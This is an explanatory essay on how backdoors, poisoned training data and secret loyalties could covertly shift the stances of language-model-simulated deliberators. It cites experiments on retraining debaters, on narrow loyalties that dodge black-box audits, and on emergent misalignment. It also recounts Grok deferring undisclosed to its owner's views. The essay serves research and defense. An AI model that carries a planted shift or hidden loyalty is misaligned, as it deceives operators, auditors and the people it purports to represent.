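# Hidden backdoors and poisoned training data in models that simulate human deliberators

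## Simulated deliberators and the models they run on

A simulated deliberator is a language model prompted or trained to answer and argue as a particular person, or a particular kind of person, would. Researchers assemble panels of them to fill in surveys, debate policy and vote. In *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulated adults with different levels of skill, each based on survey data, evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated Koreans debate the fate of two nuclear reactors, chosen because a real panel debated them in 2017 and left records for comparison. In principle, simulated panels could also debate much larger questions, including what humanity ought to value.

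The members of a simulated panel usually run on the same underlying model, so anyone who alters that model can affect all of them at once. Could a developer or an outside attacker secretly alter it to steer the simulated people toward chosen conclusions? If so, how long would the change last, and who could find it? No published study appears to have planted hidden behaviour in a simulated deliberation and then had auditors look for it. Any answer has to rely on separate experiments on simulated debate, planted bias and model auditing, and on inference to connect them.

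### From training text to a simulated person

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, determine those probabilities. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the tokens people actually wrote become more probable. In symbols, if $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ for the tokens of a text, pretraining tries to make

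$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

as small as possible. The sum is large when the model gave a low probability to what came next. To write, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

A pretrained model will continue any kind of text, which makes it awkward to use as a product, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For commercial assistants, this mostly means rewarding answers that human raters like. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works against simulation, because it favors agreeable, positive answers that a realistic citizen often wouldn't give. The paper cites an experiment in which GPT-4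 was more trusting than human participants. Developers can also fine-tune a model specifically for simulation. The paper describes a team that trained an open model on data from 160 experiments with human subjects and got better predictions than existing cognitive models gave.

In prompting, the user puts a persona before the question, without changing the model's weights. The persona tells the model whom to simulate, and can be a description, an interview transcript or a survey record. It can be as brief as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", an example from Anthis and colleagues. Developers can also fine-tune a model on one person's records, or use retrieval, in which software searches those records for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The choice matters for deliberation. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier finding that fine-tuning better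 captures how a person chats, while retrieval and memory do better on the person's opinions and preferences.

Even a detailed persona leaves most questions open. Someone's age, county and occupation do not settle whether that person thinks future generations count as much as the present one, and neither do most interviews. The model's weights supply the missing answers. Joon Sung Park, who led the best-known project of this kind, told Stanford HAI in *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities* that the simulation relies on the interview together with the psychological and social-science expertise already in the model. That is a strength in an honest simulation, but it also implies, though Park does not draw this inference, that part of every simulated opinion comes from weights the simulated person had no part in shaping.

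### Respondents, twins and representatives

The oldest and cheapest method builds a respondent from demographics. *S$^2$-MAS* (2026) summarises work in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short backstories made of social and demographic facts, then compared the answers of each simulated subgroup with those in real survey samples. Such a respondent represents a type of person, so there is no individual who could read its answers and object. The method scales easily, and *S$^2$-MAS* comes with 500 million personas.

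Wellyanto and colleagues use "twin" to mean a simulation of one specific person. Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They recruited participants to match the country on age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which followed an existing script that begins with the person's life story and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts average 6,491 words. Participants then took the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality inventory and several behavioural experiments, and repeated these measures two weeks later.

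The researchers questioned a twin by putting the person's record into a model's prompt with an instruction to imitate that person, leaving out the person's real answer to the question being asked. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. Twins built from both interview and survey answers matched 72.8% of people's General Social Survey answers, while twins built from demographics alone matched 60.4%. People matched 79.5% of their own answers when they retook the survey. Michael Bernstein, one of Park's collaborators, said in Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality?* that two hours of interview fall far short of capturing a whole person but seem to be enough to get a sense of someone's attitudes.

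An AI representative goes further than a twin because it takes part in a decision for a named person, who can inspect and correct what it does. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public web platform of the same name where agents (models set up to act with some independence) deliberate for absent users. An agent first interviews its user and records the results in a memory, a free-text document that carries over between deliberations. At intervals the user sets, the agent checks the open deliberations and joins those for which the memory seems sufficient. In each one, it writes a short opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements from other agents, and may add a candidate of its own.

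The platform combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time. If the results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the rule discounts the narrowest win. The winner becomes the group's current consensus statement. When a new candidate arrives, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, so nobody has to vote again.

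Users can edit anything their agent has produced, and a weekly email shows them the action that another language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. By the time of writing, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents. Only 8 of the 91 users whose platform-run agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one.

Low and colleagues also measured how similar the opinions in a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means that two texts are effectively the same. Opinions that agents wrote unattended averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In the worst case, 36 of 54 unattended opinions opened with an identical phrase, although almost all the agents had a substantial memory. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues take this as a sign that the opinions may reflect the model's own leanings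 instead of what the agent has recorded about its user. This is weak evidence, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it is consistent with the worry about gaps in the persona.

### Votes, distributions and arguments

A deliberation can produce a vote, a distribution of stances (the positions people report, as choices or ratings) or a body of arguments. The differences matter to anyone trying to corrupt the result or detect corruption. If 52 of 100 simulated deliberators favour a proposal and three of them change sides, the majority vote flips but the distribution barely changes. If 90 favour it and 30 change sides, the proposal still passes but the distribution changes substantially.

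*Conditional Endorsement* collects an explanation along with each rating, and its method includes language-model tools for sorting the explanations into themes. Head counts matter less for explanations than for ratings, because a reader can weigh a good argument without caring how many simulated people made it. But if no one on the panel makes a particular argument, nothing in the transcript shows that it is missing.

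Habermolt reduces each deliberation to one statement, and the method it uses affects what that statement says. Low and colleagues compared ten procedures on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. The platform's own voting loop produced the statements that best represented the agents, but they were vague, and the judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single prompt asking a model to read all the opinions and be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. It is unclear whether these more specific statements still represented the agents, because the judges disagreed sharply. One preferred them to a plain synthesis of the opinions in 26% of clear-cut comparisons and the other in 87%. The plain synthesis came from the same procedure with a different prompt, so a line or two of instruction was enough to change what the group appeared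 to have concluded.

### The long reflection

Most uses of simulated deliberators are modest, such as piloting a survey or previewing a debate. The stakes would be far higher if anyone used them for what the philosopher William MacAskill calls the long reflection. He described the idea in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. Aristotle was brilliant and morally committed but still thought slavery was justified, and MacAskill argues that people today probably hold views their descendants will find just as appalling. He therefore thinks it is very valuable to learn more about ethics, and to keep options open, before humanity commits itself to one kind of civilisation or spreads to the stars. He imagines a time when the risk of extinction has fallen almost to zero and perhaps 10 billion people spend 10,000 years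 debating what is of value. He considers that delay trivial compared with a future of billions of years.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that the essay *For A Deep Reflection* quotes, also puts the period after humanity has secured its survival, when it can "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists proposed lengths from "centuries (or more)" in Ord to perhaps a million years in another of MacAskill's interviews. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues for aiming at a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, and he now treats the long reflection as one proposal for what such a society would look like.

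The economist Robin Hanson is among the idea's opponents. In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter attributes the disagreement to values, since Hanson has little interest in steering the far future by present standards.

No published work appears to defend the proposal that a panel of language-model simulations should do this reflecting in humanity's place. The closest proposal is much older than today's models. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines an AI system's goal as, roughly, whatever a precisely specified human would write down after deliberating for a very long time in a virtual environment. Christiano did not think this was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and it requires an exact mathematical description of a human being, which nobody has. MacAskill told the interviewer Lucas Perry in 2018 that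 it would be reckless simply to instruct AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to supply arguments and leave the judgment to people, at least at first.

Still, a case for simulating the people can be assembled from separately published claims. Ten billion people debating for 10,000 years comes to a hundred trillion person-years. Even ordinary citizens' assemblies are expensive and slow to convene, as Low and colleagues note, and they reach only a small fraction of the population. Brain emulations, which are working computer copies of particular human brains, might think much faster than the originals, but no one can make one. Language models already exist, and many copies can run at once. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes "proxy citizens" whose staged debates let scholars study deliberation without convening live participants. Time may also be too short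 for a 10,000-year debate among real people. In *Viatopia*, MacAskill expects people to face decisions that could set the course of the future indefinitely during a transition to superintelligence, which he thinks has already begun.

A major weakness in the case is that no one can check a simulated panel against what humanity would conclude after centuries of argument, whereas Park and colleagues could check their simulated twins against what the same people said two weeks later. If a panel returned a surprising verdict, there would be no known correct answer to show whether it was a moral discovery or the result of tampering.

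### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned data

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only under a certain condition. For example, a cooking assistant might answer questions normally but end its answer with a limerick whenever a question mentions rhubarb.

The trigger is the condition that activates a backdoor, and it can be a phrase, a topic or a kind of speaker. The cooking assistant's trigger is the mention of rhubarb.

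Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data so that the model learns a behaviour its trainer did not intend. A prankster could do this to the cooking assistant by slipping rhubarb recipes that end in limericks into its developer's fine-tuning data.

Backdoors and poisoning often occur together, but neither requires the other. A developer can train a backdoor into its own model on purpose, with no outsider involved, and poisoned data can shift a model's answers in general, without any trigger.

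## What counts as a planted stance shift

A planted stance shift is a deliberate, undisclosed change to a model that moves the stances of simulated deliberators on chosen questions. Models also give slanted answers for many innocent reasons, so the definition must distinguish tampering from accident.

Take a question with two sides, such as whether a country should ban factory farming. Let $S(M, p, q, c)$ be the probability that model $M$, simulating person $p$, takes a given side on question $q$ in context $c$. The context is everything else the model reads before answering, including the wording of the question and whatever the other deliberators have argued so far. If $M$ is the original model and $M'$ the altered one, the shift is

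$$\Delta(p,q,c) = S(M',p,q,c) - S(M,p,q,c).$$

Suppose a simulated dairy farmer supports the ban in 20% of runs on the original model and 35% on the altered one. The shift is 15 percentage points for that farmer, that question and that context. It might be zero for a simulated vegan who supports the ban anyway. A well-made backdoor would keep the shift near zero wherever the trigger is absent.

The shift is planted if somebody intended it and did not disclose it. Intent and nondisclosure are facts about people, so measuring $\Delta$ cannot establish them.

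The real person does not appear in this formula. To bring them in, let $H$ be the probability that the real person would take the same side. Leaving out $p$, $q$ and $c$ for brevity, the altered model's total error is

$$S(M') - H = \Delta + [S(M) - H].$$

The bracketed term is the baseline error, the gap that existed before anyone tampered with the model. Someone who has only the altered model and the real people's answers can measure the total gap but cannot tell how much of it is $\Delta$.

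### Slants that nobody planted

Baseline error can be large. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), 33.2% of human respondents described themselves as "quite interested" in politics, compared with 79.7% of respondents simulated by a Gemini model and 88.6% of those simulated by GPT-5-mini. The simulated respondents were also more pro-environmental and less authoritarian than the human ones. Assistant training, which pulls models towards agreeable answers, could explain these differences, but the study's design could not separate its effect from other causes, such as what the model learned in pretraining or inferred from cues in the persona.

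Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, came closer to isolating it by comparing three open base models, which had only gone through pretraining, with the same models after they were trained further to become assistants. Both versions answered 59 questions from a Pew survey on economics, using personas such as a Republican, a Protestant or someone with a high income. On average, between 25% and 27% of the base models' answers would have to change for the simulated distribution to match the human one, compared with between 37% and 46% of the assistants' answers. The assistants also roughly doubled the real differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size.

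That fits the formula's definition of a stance shift, with the base model as $M$ and the assistant as $M'$. The shift is large and affects every persona. But nothing suggests that any developer meant to caricature simulated Protestants, so it is not planted. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Grief-Albert and colleagues could not check whether the pattern holds for the leading commercial models, because their developers do not release the base versions.

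A model's general political lean is also a different quantity, because it describes the answers the model gives without a persona. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far 200,000 persona descriptions moved seven open models from that default, and found that the larger models moved further. So a left-leaning assistant may still produce a convincing conservative, and personas may lean even when the assistant's default is neutral. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) gives some reason to distrust neutral defaults. Its experiments pushed a model's internal activity in a partisan direction. The base model's text shifted to match, but the assistant version's text stayed balanced even though the partisan structure was still present inside the model. Whether a persona would bring that structure back into the text is a separate question.

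Some slants are intentional but disclosed. A developer could announce that its simulated citizens give extra weight to future generations, and anyone who disliked this could use another model. American procurement rules use similar tests of intent and disclosure. Executive Order 14319 (Federal Register, July 2025) covers language models that the federal government buys. Their developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

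Disclosure is the hardest criterion to define. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's instructions for applying the order, requires agencies to ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies may also ask for system prompts (standing instructions placed before every conversation) and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, but should avoid demanding the weights where practicable. A vendor could supply all of this and reveal nothing about a planted shift. A statement that the developer "tuned for balance" would reveal little more. For a simulated panel, a sensible threshold is that the disclosure must let whoever runs the panel predict which answers will shift and in which direction.

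### Secret loyalties and fixed triggers

A simple backdoor has one trigger and one response, both fixed in advance. It counts as a planted stance shift only if the response is a change of stance, so a cooking assistant backdoored to write limericks does not count.

The concept closest to a planted stance shift is the secret loyalty, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduces as a neglected danger. The summary *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says a model has one when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors, users or others affected. This actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or a single executive. If a company alters a model so that simulated citizens oppose regulating that company, it has created both a secret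 loyalty and a planted stance shift. But an engineer who secretly makes every panel condemn factory farming, out of sincere conviction, has planted a shift without serving a principal. And a model with a secret loyalty could leak documents belonging to its principal's rivals without changing any simulated person's opinion.

The distinction affects how an auditor can search. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are roughly 25 high-priority principals, plus another 500 to 2,000 counting every insider at the leading laboratories with access to training. An auditor can work through a list of those principals, but has no comparable list of the moral conclusions somebody might want a panel to reach.

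Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by activation breadth and action breadth. At the narrow end of activation breadth, a specific trigger, such as a password, activates the loyalty. At the broad end, the model assesses every interaction for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth ranges from one response fixed in advance to whatever the model judges most useful at the time. Planted stance shifts can combine almost any activation breadth with almost any action breadth, as the invented examples below show.

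| When the shift operates | The attacker fixes the response | The model chooses the response |
|---|---|---|
| After a set phrase | Every deliberator votes for one option | Each deliberator promotes the option in whatever way seems likely to work |
| On one topic | Support for one policy rises whenever the policy comes up | Deliberators raise doubts, concede points or keep quiet, whichever helps the policy |
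| In any conversation | All personas lean slightly towards one moral view | Deliberators look for openings to advance the view in any debate |

The bottom left cell fits the map a little awkwardly, because a model with a constant lean doesn't assess anything. It still counts as broad if activation breadth means the range of conditions in which the behaviour appears, as it does in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. That essay also has an example for the middle row, a model that is helpful on almost everything but nudges users towards North Korea's framing in conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions.

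Experiments such as *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) have installed loyalties near the narrow end of both axes, and Kwon and colleagues treat the feasibility of broad loyalties as an open question. Many useful planted shifts would not need broad loyalties. An attacker can specify a stance in advance, and a model playing a dairy farmer already produces reasons that suit a dairy farmer. The model might therefore produce fitting arguments for a planted conclusion without further work by the attacker. This is an inference from how persona prompting works, and the loyalty experiments did not test it.

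### Hard cases

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to be balanced on politics, and the training shifts its personas' views a long way on immigration alone. The shift was an accident if nobody noticed it, and planted if the developer wanted it and used balance as cover. The case is harder if the developer discovers the shift in testing, says nothing and releases the model anyway. If the same developer would have fixed an equally large shift in the opposite direction, they kept this one because of its direction, which is close enough to intending it to count as planted.

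Changing a model's instructions doesn't count as planting a stance shift, because it leaves the trained network unchanged. Elon Musk describes Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, as committed to political neutrality, but its answers shifted when xAI changed its system prompts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive prompts xAI had used. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper as saying that more than half of the answers had moved to the right by 11 July 2025. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Hidden instructions like these could also corrupt a panel, but removing them restores the original answers. The Decoder reports that a business version of Grok, which ran without them,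 was much more neutral on the same questions.

Developers intend and disclose safety training, but it may also change what extreme personas say. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, sorted into four levels from moral paragons to villains. Another model marked each performance down for inconsistency with the character. Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The large drop between flawed but good characters and egoists matters more for a deliberation than the trouble with villains, since any real public includes many people who put themselves first. If the result carries over from fiction to simulated citizens, panels will overstate support for proposals that ask for sacrifice. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training causes the drop, but they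 did not compare versions of one model with and without it, so this remains a hypothesis. Even if they are right, the shift does not count as planted, because it is a by-product of the training.

By-products can be larger and stranger than this. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on computer code with security flaws, which has no obvious connection to morals. They then asked each model 30 questions from a standard moral questionnaire, ten times over, in the role of 100 different personas. GPT-4o originally chose one of the two extreme ratings for 19% of its answers, and after training on the flawed code it did so for 73%. But a control copy trained on sound code chose an extreme rating 48% of the time, so harmless fine-tuning had also changed many moral answers. An auditor who finds a large $\Delta$ therefore learns very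 little about whether anyone intended the shift.

In the best-known real case, a model looked up its owner's opinions before answering. In *Grok* (July 2025), Willison described asking the newly released Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The visible reasoning showed the model searching X for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered "Israel". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported that Grok 4 frequently consulted Musk's positions before responding. AFP's test question was whether to colonise Mars. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, complained that the behaviour was undocumented.

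The model's deference to Musk was certainly undisclosed, but it is much more doubtful that anyone intended it. Willison got the model to print its system prompt, which did not mention Musk, and guessed that the behaviour arose because the model had information about who built it and who owned the company. A few days later, xAI similarly explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it had none and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added an instruction to answer from independent analysis. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI also said a fix to the underlying model was coming. On this evidence, the case fails the test of intent, so it is neither a planted stance shift nor a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues cite it only as an illustration of how undisclosed deference to one person can look in a deployed system.

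When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, the model ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. Its deference seems to have depended on being asked for its own view. In a simulated deliberation, "you" refers to the persona, so the deference might disappear, or it might carry over into the persona's answer. Neither Willison's test nor AFP's gave the model a persona.

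Finally, a stance shift that makes a simulation more accurate still counts as planted if it was intended and undisclosed. If a real voter has a 40% chance of supporting a policy, the original model estimates 55%, and an engineer secretly adjusts the model until it estimates 42%, the engineer has planted a shift of minus 13 points, even though the error has fallen from 15 points to 2.

The definition counts the engineer's secret fix as a planted shift, even though the voter is better represented than before. There are two reasons to accept this. First, the fix is an improvement only because someone knows the 40%, and nobody has such a figure for the questions where planted shifts would matter most. On those questions, a secret "correction" is just the engineer's own opinion of what the voter ought to conclude. Second, if a model scores well on questions people can check, they will trust it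 on questions they can't. Under this definition, a planted shift is not always harmful.

### The missing correct answer

Most work on simulated opinion assumes that there is a right answer. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which training rewards the model for matching the stance that each persona's real respondent reported in a survey on each policy question. The long reflection has no such record, so $H$ is unknown. There may not even be a single answer, because the same person could plausibly reach different conclusions depending on which arguments came first.

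In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) judge an agent that stands in for a person by the result of the discussion. Low and colleagues paraphrase the criterion as reaching the same collective outcome that the human would have reached. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues reject the requirement that the agent write exactly what its human would write. They consider it too strict, because much of what people write is style that has no bearing on the decision, and also too lax, because small differences in behaviour can compound as a discussion goes on.

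Formally, let $\pi^*$ be how the real participants behave and $\tilde\pi$ how the group behaves once agents replace some or all of them. Let $\tau$ be the decision procedure, $f$ the distribution of outcomes that behaviour and procedure produce together, and $Q$ a list of how much each participant values an outcome $\omega$. The quality of the representation is

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}Q(\omega),\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde\pi,\tau)}Q(\omega)\big),$$

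where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the discrepancy between its two arguments. Lower is better. Taking the maximum means that the agents must do well under the least favourable procedure and set of values in whatever range one chooses to consider.

Jarrett and colleagues tried this on records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had debated political questions in groups of three to five. In each debate, a language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models to write the critiques and tested them on people and questions not in the training data. When these models replaced the participants, estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. Models without the fine-tuning did significantly worse.

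The criterion is attractive for catching a planted shift because it ignores harmless changes of phrasing and measures damage to the group's decision, which is probably what an attacker wants. The experiment also shows why the whole panel has to be tested together. Replacing one person's critique made little difference even when the replacement was poor, apparently because the mediator disregards outliers, but replacing everyone's made much more. Swapping in one agent at a time could therefore miss a shift that affects the whole panel.

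The criterion also has gaps. It compares how much participants value the outcomes, not the outcomes themselves. If $Q$ contains only a score for agreement, as it did in the experiment, an attacker could steer a panel from one statement to an equally popular one and the agents would still count as perfect representatives. The scores came from a model trained to predict agreement, and Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement would be a firmer basis. They also simulated only the critiques and used real people's opinions, and they intend such agents for simulation, not as substitutes for human accountability.

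The criterion has deeper problems when applied to the long reflection. It needs a $\pi^*$ that nobody has observed, and it treats each participant's preferences as fixed, whereas the point of a long reflection is that people may come to want different things. Scoring the outcome by the values people bring to the debate penalises moral progress, but scoring it by the values they leave with requires knowing how the debate would have ended.

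A planted shift is still well defined in these conditions because $\Delta$ compares two models and does not involve $H$. But measuring $\Delta$ directly requires a copy of the unaltered model. A developer that tampered with its own product may hold the only copy, and if it made the change during pretraining, an unaltered version may never have existed.

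## How one altered model moves every simulated person

A model's weights determine whatever a persona leaves unspecified, so someone who alters the weights can change what a simulated person says without touching the persona. The size of the change depends on how much of the person's stance comes from the persona rather than from the model's own tendencies.

### What the persona leaves open

*Answering the persona, not the person* separates the two influences. The researchers gave two models 31 facts about each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, including 21 ratings of personal values. They compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with those of the real respondents. The personas strongly affected the models' answers. The 31 facts explained about 70% of the variation in those answers, compared with 19% for the real respondents.

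Yet the average answer was off as well, by 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The two models erred in opposite directions on whether most people can be trusted. Gemini's simulated respondents were 0.56 standard deviations less trusting than the real ones, and GPT-5-mini's were 0.49 more trusting. Both models were given the same personas, so the gap of about one standard deviation came from the models.

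Models also differ from people in which personal traits best predict their answers. Caring about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in how responsible GPT-5-mini's simulated respondents felt for climate change. For real respondents the figure was 25%, and their country was a better predictor. An attacker could therefore try to change how a model links one trait to one stance, instead of changing its general lean. Changing the link between caring about nature and feeling responsible, for example, might move only the simulated people who care about nature. This is an inference, since the researchers did not alter either model.

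Ordinary retraining can also move a whole simulated population. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave the same personas to versions of one model from successive stages of training. The personas were based on World Values Survey respondents in twelve countries. Before any assistant training, the simulated answers were 1.22 times as spread out as the human ones. After the first stage, which trains the model on example instructions and responses, the ratio fell to 0.59. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would hardly have noticed that the spread of opinion had halved.

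The underlying model may also affect how much attention each simulated person receives. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, rotated the same personas among different models on a simulated social network. In runs with four models, the model behind an account explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments its posts drew, compared with 5.6% for the persona. Comments measure attention, though, and a post can draw many without changing anyone's stance.

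### Retraining the model behind a debate

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, appear to have been the first to show directly that retraining a model shifts the views of the debaters it simulates. They had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. The debates covered gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, the issues that most divided the parties in a 2023 Pew survey. Each story had to fit its party's position on all four, so every persona had views on the topics debated.

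Some debates included a third speaker, whose whole persona was "You are an American", to represent the model's default view. Before each debate and after every round, the researchers asked each debater to rate from 0 to 10 how serious a problem the topic was. They kept the ratings out of the transcript so the ratings could not influence the discussion. They ran each set-up 40 times with different personas and averaged the results.

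The default speaker's view held steady and the partisans moved towards it. On guns, racism and climate change, the default view was close to the Democrats', so the Republicans moved much further. On illegal immigration, it favoured neither party, and both sides moved towards the middle. Most of the movement came in the first round. The partisans moved the same way when the researchers left out the default speaker, and Republicans became more moderate even when they debated only other Republicans. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England, in which discussion among like-minded voters increased polarisation.

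The drift alone does not prove that the model's lean caused it, because debaters might become more conciliatory as they talk. The researchers therefore changed the lean by training Mistral 7B, a small open model, on answers it had written as a Republican to general questions about politics. Then they reran the debates with the original personas. The debaters' ratings moved in the Republican direction on all four topics. Debaters rated climate change, guns and racism as less serious problems than before, and illegal immigration as a more serious one. Training on answers written as a Democrat moved the ratings the other way or left them almost unchanged, perhaps because the model already leaned towards the Democrats on most of the topics.

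Taubenfeld and colleagues give exact figures only for the default speaker at the end of the racism debate. The partisans' shifts appear only as lines on graphs, which show the direction but not the precise size. The default speaker rated the problem 8.4 on the original model and between 0.4 and 5.1 on five retrained versions. The version that produced the 0.4 scored only about two percentage points lower than the original on each of two standard tests of general ability, so a drastic change of opinion need not come with a noticeable loss of general ability.

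This is good evidence that the underlying model can override an explicit persona, but weaker evidence about a planted stance shift. The models date from 2023 and were far less capable than current ones. The researchers made the change openly, used no trigger, and moved a whole political outlook instead of one chosen conclusion. The retrained model also produced the ratings, so part of the shift may reflect how it answers rating questions rather than what the debaters argued.

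In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) dealt with the ratings problem by having a separate model score what each debater said. Across five other models, Republicans again drifted towards the Democrats, while Democrats and neutral speakers mostly stayed near their starting positions. But on some topics, debaters from the same party made each other more extreme, which did not happen in the earlier study. The results support the earlier finding of drift, but Bandaru and colleagues did not retrain any model.

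Some kinds of retraining may not affect every persona. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares how different kinds of fine-tuning change what a model internally treats as true. Training a model to play a character made it perform fluently but changed it surprisingly little internally. The internal change was much broader in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. So an attacker who taught a model to play one zealot might leave its other characters much as they were. But when Taubenfeld and colleagues trained a model on one partisan's answers, its other characters changed too. It is therefore hard to predict how far a given change will spread without testing it on many personas.

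### Debaters who never hear each other

If the drift comes from the model, debaters should drift even with nobody to persuade them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested this on six models, most of them recent. Each debate had six simulated Koreans, three on each side of a policy question, who spoke once a round for three rounds. A private survey recorded their positions before the debate and after each round. The researchers then ran the same debaters in a "sealed monologue", where each spoke as often as before but saw only its own earlier turns.

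Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of debaters had changed sides by the end of the debates, and 39% to 44% by the end of the monologues. In five of the six models, the average number of people on each side differed by less than 0.5 out of six between debate and monologue. On whether to put environmental protection before economic growth, rooms running on GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, ended with an average of 5.7 people for the environment in both formats.

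Speaking seems to matter even when there is no audience. When the researchers repeated the survey without letting anyone speak, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. Answers to factual questions can also be unstable. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to reconsider its answers to multiple-choice questions without showing it anyone else's, and it changed 37% of them. Anyone who counts changes of mind in a debate without a control like this will attribute changes to persuasion that would have happened anyway.

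Peers still had some influence. Hao and colleagues found that 29% of the answers that survived reconsideration switched to another agent's answer once the model could see it. In the Korean debates, the influence was clearest on whether to protect the environment through tougher penalties or voluntary effort, the only question on which GPT-6-sol's personas were fairly evenly divided beforehand. An average of 2.5 people favored penalties at the end of the debates on that question, compared with 1.95 at the end of the monologues. Interaction may matter most when the model doesn't strongly favor one answer.

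The monologues suggest that an attacker could steer a panel without a persuasive speaker or a clever argument. Changing the model's lean could move each member separately, and the transcript would still look like people convincing one another. This is an inference, because the experiment used unaltered models. The experiment also covered only a handful of Korean policy questions, none of them about what humanity should ultimately value.

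Unlike Taubenfeld's debaters, the simulated people in the experiment did not always drift towards the opinion the model gives without a persona. One question offered two ways to help young families with housing: looser income limits on loans, or more homes reserved for newlyweds and parents. Without a persona, GPT-4.1-mini always chose the reserved homes. Yet its rooms ended with about four of six people favouring looser limits, whether everyone, half the room or nobody had favoured them at the start. An attacker would therefore have to change what the model predicts such people would say, which may differ from what it says as an assistant.

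The same study reduced the movement in some debates by adding a line to each agent's first speaking prompt that restated which side it was on. Without the line, 40% to 50% of agents changed sides, depending on the model and on how the researchers assigned positions, compared with 0% to 27% with it. The line seems to work through the agent's own speeches, because hiding those speeches from the survey brought back much of the movement. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* does not establish the exact mechanism. The model may be keeping its answers consistent or treating the line as an instruction.

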